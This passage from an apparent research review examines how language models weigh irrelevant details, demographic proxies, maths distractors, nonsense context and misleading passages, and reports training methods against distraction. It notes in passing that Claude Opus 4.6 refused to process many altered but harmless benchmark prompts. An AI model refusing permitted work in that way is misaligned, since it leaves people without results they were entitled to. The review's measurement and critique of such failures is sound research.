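| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The visible order seems to cause part of the excess, although the difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance. The order can't fully explain Qwen's excess, because Qwen still relied on the codes. A low score may not mean that a model recognized the field as irrelevant, since the codes may just be hard to use and the researchers didn't test codes that predicted risk.

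Feature names also mattered, as they did when Ma and colleagues hid the column names of real tables. When Wu and Xiao gave the same proxy values social names, such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score", Claude's reliance on useless proxies fell from 19.7 points to −1.0 in prompts without examples, and the other models' reliance fell by 6.6 to 15.2 points. In those prompts, the models were told that higher values mean greater severity, but a high community health index suggests the opposite, so they may partly have been reading the names sensibly. They may also have learned in training to be cautious about fields linked to social groups, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

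Whatever caused the reduction, it nearly disappeared for Claude when the prompt contained eighty examples. Claude's reliance on the socially named proxies was then 18.6 points, although they still contributed nothing to risk. Chance correlations don't explain this result. When the researchers constructed examples in which each proxy had exactly zero linear correlation with the risk scores, Claude's reliance was still 15.7 points, compared with −1.0 for the learner.

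### Real hospital records

Wu and Xiao also tested Claude on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. Claude had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The researchers based the risk scores on nine clinical fields that are rather weak predictors of whether a patient returns to hospital within thirty days. The patient's payer (usually an insurer) and source of admission did not affect the scores and served as proxies for race. The prompt left out race itself, but the researchers replaced these two fields with values typical of the other racial group.

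Across 1,200 pairs, the replacement changed Claude's choices by only 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.9). This fits the idea that a visible scale encourages excess reliance, since the fields have no natural order. The support is weak, however, because the replacement changed either field for only 379 of the targets and rarely changed the payer.

The researchers therefore changed the payer directly, from the private insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. This time they gave Medicaid real weight in the risk scores, including those in the examples. The change was worth 10.4 points under the true rule, but it moved Claude's choices by 40.3 points. So Claude can use a field whose values have no visible order, and in this case it gave a relevant field about four times the correct weight.

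These results depend on the choice of reference learner. The learner is given the fact that risk is a weighted sum and told how noisy the scores are, while the models had to infer both. Its prior also treats all fields alike, although the name "inflammation composite" on a list of clinical indicators is a good reason to expect that field to matter. A learner whose prior reflected this would rely on the proxy more, at least at first. Still, eighty examples were enough for the learner to rank 98% of the pairs correctly, so there was plenty of evidence to correct a mistaken prior. It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary use, since few people ask a model to infer a twelve-part formula from a list of numbers and then answer with a single choice.

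### Typing errors and tone in medical messages

Researchers can test how a model reads patients' messages by changing something that seems medically irrelevant and checking whether the advice changes, since nobody has a formula for the correct weight of each detail. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered health questions from Reddit and case summaries of cancer patients in nine ways, then asked four models, including GPT-4, what care each patient needed. Because the models' answers vary between runs, the researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed when they repeated the original message.

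Adding typing errors changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home in an additional 7.0% of cases, adding extra white space in 6.4%, and rewriting in more colourful language in 12.9%. Extra white space carries practically no information about a patient's health. Typing errors could carry a little, because confusion or a stroke can affect someone's writing, though here a simple program inserted them. Colourful language is harder to dismiss, because people in severe pain may well write more dramatically, and because a small language model did the rewriting and could have altered the description of the symptoms.

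In *Sense and Sensitivity*, a later benchmark paper, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by asking doctors about the rewritten cases too. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. They treated the majority view of three physicians on the original case as correct. A rewrite that changed the physicians' majority view might have changed the medical facts, so they ran a separate analysis without those cases.

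In the remaining cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The accuracy of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, fell by 13.0 and 14.2 points. The cues probably didn't carry enough information to justify such large changes. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favors them because the cases were selected for the physicians' consistency. A rewrite can also make a case slightly more or less urgent without changing a yes-or-no recommendation. None of the five models is recent, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

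Some personal details carry medical information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social descriptions. The models sent patients described as homeless to urgent care more often, which might be partly justified because these patients have no home to rest in. The models also recommended more advanced scans for patients with high incomes than for others with the same symptoms, which is much harder to justify. Deleting all such details would remove useful information along with the irrelevant cues, and *Calibrated?* (2026) points out that models can often infer the details anyway from a patient's writing style or family history.

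### Names on résumés

A program that screens job applicants has to respond to their qualifications and ignore what's irrelevant to the job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. When one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time. When two candidates were equally qualified, the correct response was to choose neither, but the models they tested didn't do this reliably.

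Changing an applicant's apparent gender and nothing else is difficult. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in each pair. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries that were on average 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the versions also described the applicant differently. A man might be called a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager", which could be real evidence about the kind of job each would get.

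The researchers therefore varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four of the models in two roles. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. So a substantial part of the apparent response to gender was a response to wording that may have been relevant.

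Tests that change only the name give a clearer result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared about 24,000 pairs of otherwise identical applications on each of 14 models. The study assigned names at random, so they carried no information about qualifications. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended an interview 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with distinctively White names. Every newer model either showed no clear difference or favoured distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

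Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. To check whether their method could detect bias, they added artificial biases to the triage rankings. The method recovered a large bias almost exactly but couldn't distinguish a small one from zero, so names may still have small effects.

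An applicant's position in the list affected these rankings at least as much as race did. Being listed first raised an applicant by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. The researchers had balanced the order so that position carried no information about quality.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models always gave equal ranks to four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect the identical content rather than caution about race. Either way, such a test can't show how a model treats names in ordinary applications, where the candidates differ in other ways.

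### Evidence and fairness

A feature can be statistically relevant and still be unfair to use. Men earn more than women on average, so a model might predict applicants' earnings more accurately by using their gender. An employer who set salaries by those predictions would reproduce the gap. Gao and colleagues judge hiring by a standard of equal treatment, so they consider favouring either group wrong whether or not a name predicts anything.

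Wu and Xiao do not settle whether the models they audit are fair. Their audit shows whether a model gives a field more weight than its predictive value supports. A model could pass and still put one group further back in the queue, because the proxies differ between groups.

A field may also predict the wrong outcome. The hospital task measured risk by whether patients came back within thirty days. Someone who needed to return but couldn't afford it would count as a success, so a payer field could predict readmission accurately and still be a poor indicator of who needs a call.

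## Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

School mathematics problems have definite answers, unlike most medical or hiring decisions, so researchers often use them to test whether a model ignores irrelevant information. They add a sentence that leaves the answer unchanged and check whether the model still answers correctly. The difficult part is writing a sentence that everyone agrees is irrelevant.

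Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school problems that need only basic arithmetic. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems to create a test called GSM-IC. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports that one such sentence could substantially lower accuracy, even on problems the models had solved without it. The models did better when the prompt contained example problems with irrelevant sentences, or when they solved each problem several times and gave the most common answer.

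Shi and colleagues used templates to generate irrelevant sentences about details such as a person's age, height or shoe size. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* that the templates make these sentences easy to spot. In one of Shi and colleagues' problems, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, who appears nowhere else in the problem. Another test, GSM-8K-Adv, includes a problem about cats in a pet shop that also gives the shop's humidity.

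Yang, Li and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 write distractors about things already in the problem, then check and revise them. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and the added distractor is that a medium pizza has 12. This is a hard negative, a distractor that resembles useful evidence. The small model Llama2-7B solved 62% of ordinary GSM8K problems, 56% of those in GSM-8K-Adv and 40% of those with the new distractors. Some of the drop to 40% may come from faulty problems, because GPT-3.5 checked its own work.

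### GSM-NoOp

The best-known test of this kind is in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2025). The paper turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A variant called GSM-NoOp adds statements that look relevant but require no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

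GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when the problems included irrelevant statements. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of the small model Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models tend to turn statements into operations, such as treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. They suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. If so, the models could well have learned to treat every number as relevant.

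GSM-Symbolic also concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi problem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. If small kiwis don't count, 185 is correct, so the mistake is in that premise and the reasoning after it is fine. The paper's other evidence was that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. A later reanalysis of 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only eight, and larger numbers in the new problems accounted for half of those.

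Worked examples had mixed effects. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and no added statement. Llama 3 8B barely improved, from 18.6% to 19.6%, but Mistral 7B, a weaker model on ordinary problems, rose from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mistral may have copied the steps of the solved versions, none of which had a step for the added statement. If so, a model can do well on this test without judging relevance.

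### Were the added statements irrelevant?

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers follow maxims. One of them, the maxim of relation, is to be relevant. Listeners expect relevance, so someone who hears that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why the speaker mentioned it. They might guess that Oliver is selling the kiwis and the small ones don't count.

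Bayes' rule shows how much mentioning a detail can change a reader's interpretation. Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 19 that the questioner wants the small kiwis left out. Suppose also that a questioner who wants this would mention their size 60% of the time, and one who doesn't would mention it 2% of the time. The mention is 30 times as likely in the first case, so the odds become 30 to 19, a probability of 0.61. If the reader knew that the questioner adds a pointless remark to every problem, the mention would no longer favour leaving the small kiwis out.

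This explains some of the errors better than others. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves and ten muffins and wants to know how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the food that was kept and answered $39. The word "if" ties the donation to the question, so that reading is understandable. Another problem gives the prices of Liam's school supplies "now", mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much he should pay now. o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices, which is not a reasonable reading of the question.

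In March 2026, researchers tested the conversational explanation by repeating the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The original NoOp problems were not public, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distractor for each of 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. Adding these distractors lowered accuracy about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then each classified the distractors as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. On the 117 problems whose distractors GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant, accuracy was only 0 to 2 percentage points lower than without distractors, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

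The test used a version of GPT-4o from the time of the original study, so the drop can't have disappeared because the model was newer. Some of the discarded distractors were also plainly faulty. One, in a basketball problem, said that officials had reclassified three of a player's baskets from three points to two, which would change the total. So at least part of the drop on the full set came from marking defensible answers wrong.

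A sample of 117 problems is large enough to rule out a drop like GPT-4o's original 32 points, but not necessarily a small one. If a model gets 95% of problems right, chance alone can move its score on 117 independent problems by about 4 points either way. The margin is wider for these problems because several can be versions of the same template, so they are not fully independent.

The two auditing models also disagreed a lot about which distractors to keep. GPT-5.5 kept 12% and Claude Opus kept 36%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. But the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection.

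A more serious problem is that a model decided what counts as irrelevant. GPT-5.5 might label a distractor ambiguous because it is, or because GPT-5.5 makes the same mistake as the models under test. If it makes the same mistake, the filter removes exactly the problems those models get wrong, and their accuracy would recover even if they judged relevance poorly. A distractor can be tempting and still plainly irrelevant, as the medium pizza is.

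People who hadn't seen the models' answers could do the audit instead. Researchers could also keep every distractor and make the question more explicit, for example by asking for the number of kiwis "of any size". Errors that come from a reasonable reading of the original question should then disappear. Until someone does this, the re-test mainly shows that these three models cope well with distractors that another model recognizes as irrelevant.

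### How people cope

People are distractible too. In the flanker task, a standard psychology experiment from 1974, they identify a target letter while other letters appear beside it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that people become slower and less accurate as distractors increase. The conversational explanation doesn't work here, because nobody would take the neighbouring letters for a hint from the questioner. So irrelevant material can interfere with people's processing even when they have no reason to think it matters, and something similar may happen in models.

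Yang, Li and colleagues cite three psychological studies from 1979 to 1999 to support the claim that irrelevant information makes word problems more cognitively demanding. One of the studies was about irrelevant information intruding on the working memory of poor problem solvers. We can't tell from these studies how many schoolchildren would subtract the small kiwis, or whether GPT-4o's 63.1% is better or worse than a child's score would be.

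### Making irrelevance certain

Yang, Huang and colleagues generate problems whose structure guarantees that the distractors are irrelevant, which avoids arguments about wording. Their test, GSM-DC, starts with a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop, so a program can put the quantities in an order where each depends only on earlier ones, and can find the steps that lead to the answer. The program then adds quantities that the solution doesn't use. Arrows may run from the solution's quantities to the new ones but never back. Finally, the program writes a sentence for each quantity and shuffles the sentences.

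In one example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets Arts Campus has, and the answer is 4 × 4 = 16. To avoid large numbers, the researchers keep only the remainder after division by 5, so they record this as 1. One distractor gives the number of T&T supermarkets on Engineering Campus. Another says that the number of seafood supermarkets on Arts Campus is the sum of the other three quantities. We need the number of meat markets to work out the number of seafood supermarkets, but not the other way round.

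A program then scores each written solution in three ways:

- Path accuracy requires the solution to include every necessary dependency and no unnecessary quantity.
- Step accuracy also requires all the arithmetic to be correct.
- Answer accuracy looks only at the final number.

A model that answers 20 because it computed 4 × 4 incorrectly passes on path accuracy but fails on the other two scores. If a model works out the number of seafood supermarkets and then correctly answers 16, it fails on path accuracy, even though the distractor did not affect its answer.

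The researchers tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, so some of the low step scores probably come from unnecessary steps that didn't affect the answer or from solutions in the wrong format.

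The researchers also describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. With δ at 0.49, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen should multiply the error rate by almost four, but Grok's step error on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%. Distractors may well have a larger effect in longer problems, but this formula doesn't reliably estimate how much larger.

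The conversational explanation is much less convincing for GSM-DC, because seafood supermarkets don't count as meat markets under any reading of the question. But a model can fail here without treating a distractor as relevant, because every extra sentence also makes the relevant ones harder to find. The test doesn't separate these two causes of failure.

### Harder and messier problems in 2026

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, moved from school problems to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They altered the text of problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, without changing the mathematics, and tested eight models. Averaged over all the alterations, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open-weight models, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell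 by 52%, but mostly because it refused to process many of the altered prompts.

These averages are weak evidence about how models judge relevance, because most of the alterations change only the format. One reverses the order of the words, and another writes the problem around the edge of a rectangle. The prompt usually explains how to undo the change. Only three alterations add irrelevant text, by mixing in a second problem line by line, word by word or character by character, with an instruction to solve only the first. Qwen3-30B scored 0% on the character version, but it may have failed because it couldn't separate the letters rather than because it misjudged which text was relevant.

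Golikov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with ordinary, unaltered text. They gave models several unrelated problems to solve in order and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models became less accurate on it as the number of earlier problems grew. The frontier models, the most capable ones available, were less affected. The open-weight models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, so the gap may reflect size and training more than whether their parameters are public.

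*GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast on school problems altered to resemble the messy requests of real users. The noise reduced the accuracy of open models from the Llama and Qwen families, while closed models were more robust. Prompting models to clean up a problem before solving it improved performance by 2–12%, and training them to do so by reinforcement learning improved it by 3–25%. But cleaning up a problem can also delete relevant details.

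### Training models to ignore distractors

If models use irrelevant numbers because their training problems rarely contained any, training on problems that do contain them should help. *Cutting Through the Noise*, the source of the humidity example, added irrelevant variables to word problems, which lowered models' performance by about 26% on average. Training models on such problems improved their performance on problems of this kind by about 8%.

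Yang, Huang and colleagues tested how many distractors the training problems should have. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with up to 15 steps. The table shows step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths.

| Distractors in the training problems | Test problems with distractors | Test problems without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
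| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| A medium number | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| A mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not lower it on clean ones. Training with only a few made the model clearly worse on clean problems, which is harder to explain. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the model trained with many distractors solved only 18.6% of the problems with distractors, compared with 13.2% for the model trained without any. Adding a search procedure that tried several possible next steps and scored them with a second model raised the 18.6% to 24.2%.

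Distractors may also interfere with arithmetic. On distracting problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained on clean problems made arithmetic mistakes in about 13% of the solutions that had a correct path, compared with about 2% for a model trained with distractors. Both models had picked out the right quantities in these solutions, so misjudged relevance can't be the whole explanation.

A fixed set of distractors may become too easy as a model improves. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, address this by having a single model play two roles. It first attempts a problem eight times. It then writes two misleading hints for the same problem and attempts it eight more times with each hint. The reward for a hint is

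success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint.

If the model solves the problem in seven of eight attempts without the hint and in three of eight with it, the reward for the hint is 0.5. The reward is small when the model can hardly solve the problem even without the hint, so it favours hints that cause new mistakes. The model also receives a reward for correct solutions, with or without a hint, so it learns to solve problems despite its own hints while it learns to write more misleading ones.

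This also improved performance on ordinary problems. Across seven sets of mathematics problems without hints, the average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 52.1% for a standard reinforcement learning method with the same training budget. Fixed hints, including ones written by the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than evolving ones and lost their effect over time. Gemini's hints lowered the model's success rate by more than five points in 3.9% of training steps in the first half of training and 1.0% in the second half. For the evolving hints, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model even lowered the average scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, by 3.9 and 5.2 points.

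Most of these hints are relevant to the problem, however. They typically begin a solution correctly and then introduce a false step. For a problem about which numbers keep their value when read in another base, one hint suggested counting only those whose digits are 0, 1 or 2. A solver has to notice that this claim is false. Ignoring an irrelevant detail, such as a humidity reading, takes a different skill, which the training doesn't seem to have improved. On school problems with irrelevant sentences, the researchers' measure of lost accuracy was 2.96 for the original Qwen3-4B and 3.05 after training. The loss was already small, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects with added distractors, the loss fell from 9.39 to 4.91.

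## Unrelated text in long prompts, search results and agent work

Outside mathematics tests, a model often has to find what it needs in a lot of text. A model that answers questions from the web receives pages of search results, many of them about something else. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as searching or running code, and uses the results to choose the next one. An agent that fixes a software bug may read thousands of lines of code and logs to change one line.

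### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before each question. People can argue about whether small kiwis count, but random letters clearly have no bearing on a chemistry question, so the conversational explanation of the kiwi errors doesn't apply here.

The questions came from four tests. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam is harder still, and SimpleQA asks for single facts. The researchers tested eight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, each model answered every question 20 times without any nonsense text and 20 times with it, using each of ten nonsense texts twice.

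For each question, the change is the share of correct answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues summarize these changes in three ways:

- The average change is the mean over all questions, which equals the change in the model's accuracy.
- Instability is the mean size of the changes, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions that got worse by the most.

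Suppose a test has two questions. The nonsense raises a model's share of correct answers from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 on the second. The changes of +0.4 and −0.4 average to 0, so accuracy is 0.7 both with and without the nonsense. Instability is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4.

Chance produces some instability, because positive and negative changes can't cancel out. If a model gets a question right half the time, the accuracy of two batches of 20 answers will differ by at least 0.1 more often than not, even when the prompt is the same. To estimate this effect, the researchers drew both batches from answers to the prompts without nonsense, repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the raw instability. GPT-5.5's raw instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6 percentage points. Chance accounted for 2.2 points, which left 2.4.

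GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests. The table shows corrected results for five of the models on GPQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
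| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

The values of 13.6 and 53.2 are the highest in the study. Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 points overall, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by 53 points. Some of those questions could have landed in the worst tenth by chance, so the researchers also chose the tenth using half of the answers and measured the drop with the other half. The drop was then 61.7 points.

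An ordinary accuracy score would have shown some of these effects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's high instability on GPQA comes largely from an 8.5-point improvement, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

### Which questions change

The changes were concentrated in a few questions. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change. These questions differed almost entirely between models. The average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, and their worst tenths overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

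Measurement noise doesn't seem to be hiding a correlation between models, because when the researchers split one model's answers into random halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of affected questions. Training can alter this set. The changes in the versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B from before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.01, and worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

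Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. Three models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and the number of flags had practically no correlation with GPT-5.4's changes. GPT-5.4's uncertainty without the nonsense was a better predictor, with a modest correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change, but it didn't predict whether the nonsense would help or hurt.

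More natural material, such as unrelated web pages or a history of other questions and answers, also caused instability, and some of the affected questions were the same. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

On MMLU-Pro, about 62% of the errors that the nonsense introduced in GPT-5.4's answers were calculation mistakes. For example, when asked for 22 / 2 + 9, the model correctly divided to get 11, then added 9 and got 19 instead of 20. The model relies on the nonsense in the sense that removing it changes the answer, but nothing suggests that the model treated the made-up words as evidence about the sum. This looks like interference with the calculation rather than a misjudgment of what is relevant.

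### Documents, conversations and hard negatives

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests more realistic material. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 existing tests that cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each problem comes in four versions: with no distractor, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, or with a hard negative that a language model wrote for that problem. The table shows the average scores of three of the seven models.

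| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 80% comes from the last model's drop from 32.4 to 6.3. The averages are harmonic means, which divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score can pull the average down sharply. This model's score on a set of shop customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that alone accounts for most of the low average. With an ordinary mean, the drops are smaller but still large. This model's average falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29% rather than the reported 38%.

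The drops also varied widely between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where the answer depends on several documents. A model wrote the distractors, so some of the drops may come from faulty ones.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text can make a model misaligned. Their main example is BBQ, a test of social bias, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives. It fell only to 90.0 with random documents and to 84.0 with unrelated chats. A lower score also doesn't show that a model has acquired different goals, because a confused model will get more of these questions wrong too.

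### Why a hard negative is a different problem

Hard negatives give a model extra work because they look like answers, and the model has to determine that they don't apply. Nonsense can only interfere with work the model would do anyway, since it contains nothing the model could use.

Suppose someone asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and a search returns a page with the figure for 2016. The page has the right state, the right subject and a plausible amount, but the wrong year. Pages that match a question this closely often contain the answer, so a model has good reason to treat this one as relevant. A model that ignored every similar page would also ignore the page for 2015.

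Adding documents also makes a prompt longer, so a drop in accuracy might come from length alone. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of the documents' content. It took 270 questions, each about one long document, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. These were either hard negatives, which were on the same topic as the original document but didn't contain the answer, or unrelated documents. The unrelated documents were hard negatives from other questions, so both kinds had about the same length and came from the same sources.

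GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly with the source alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents and 70.7% with four hard negatives. Across both document counts, the difference between unrelated documents and hard negatives was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). But it was small, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four unrelated documents. Sharing a topic with the question may not be enough to make a document very distracting.

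A passage that suggests a specific wrong answer can lower accuracy much more. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly without help. They added one of two passages that pointed to the same wrong answer. One was true but about a different year, place or person. The other was false and gave that answer to the exact question asked.

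| Passages in the prompt | Models chose the wrong answer they suggested |
|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True, but about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

Given only a passage about something else, OLMo-2-13B chose the suggested answer 72.8% of the time, and the other five models averaged 20.6%. Such a passage misled most of the models fairly often on its own, but almost never when the correct passage was also present. A false passage still caused errors alongside the correct one, especially when it came first. The error rate was 38.1% in that order and 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

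The false passage makes a claim about what the question asks, so it differs from the distractors discussed so far. A reader with no better source would have some reason to believe it. A model that trusts it too much is weighing evidence badly rather than failing to recognize that something is irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognized that the true passage was about something else only 62.4% of the time, and when they did, they still chose its answer in 20.3% of cases. A model can therefore correctly judge a passage irrelevant and still use it, although it may not have made that judgment while answering.

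Telling the models to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to decline to answer, reduced wrong choices from 29.3% to 15.1% when the passage was about something else. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models mostly declined. This followed the instruction, which ruled out using knowledge from training. When the right passage was in the prompt, correct answers still fell from 98.8% to 93.8%, so the instruction also made the models neglect some relevant evidence.

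### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues tried to train models to cope with noise. They presented the training problems alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, or with both. The ordinary reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model used the hint, remembered the answer or guessed.

The proposed remedy, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a second reward for identifying the right evidence. The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares this with the information that helps and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the minimum-wage example, a model that quotes the page for 2016 but gives the correct figure from memory would earn the answer reward but not the evidence reward.

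The table shows average NoisyBench scores with hard negatives, again as harmonic means. Fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate example answers.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Better prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

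The second reward raised all three models' scores by only about 2 points beyond the ordinary reward. For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary reward provided 6.9 of the 8.8 points gained. The paper reports a much larger benefit for this model with random documents, where its score rose from 38.1 with the ordinary reward to 55.5 with both. The 55.5 appears to be a mistake, because the harmonic mean of the 11 scores listed for it is 44.6. The corrected gain of 6.5 points is still the largest that the second reward produced for this model.

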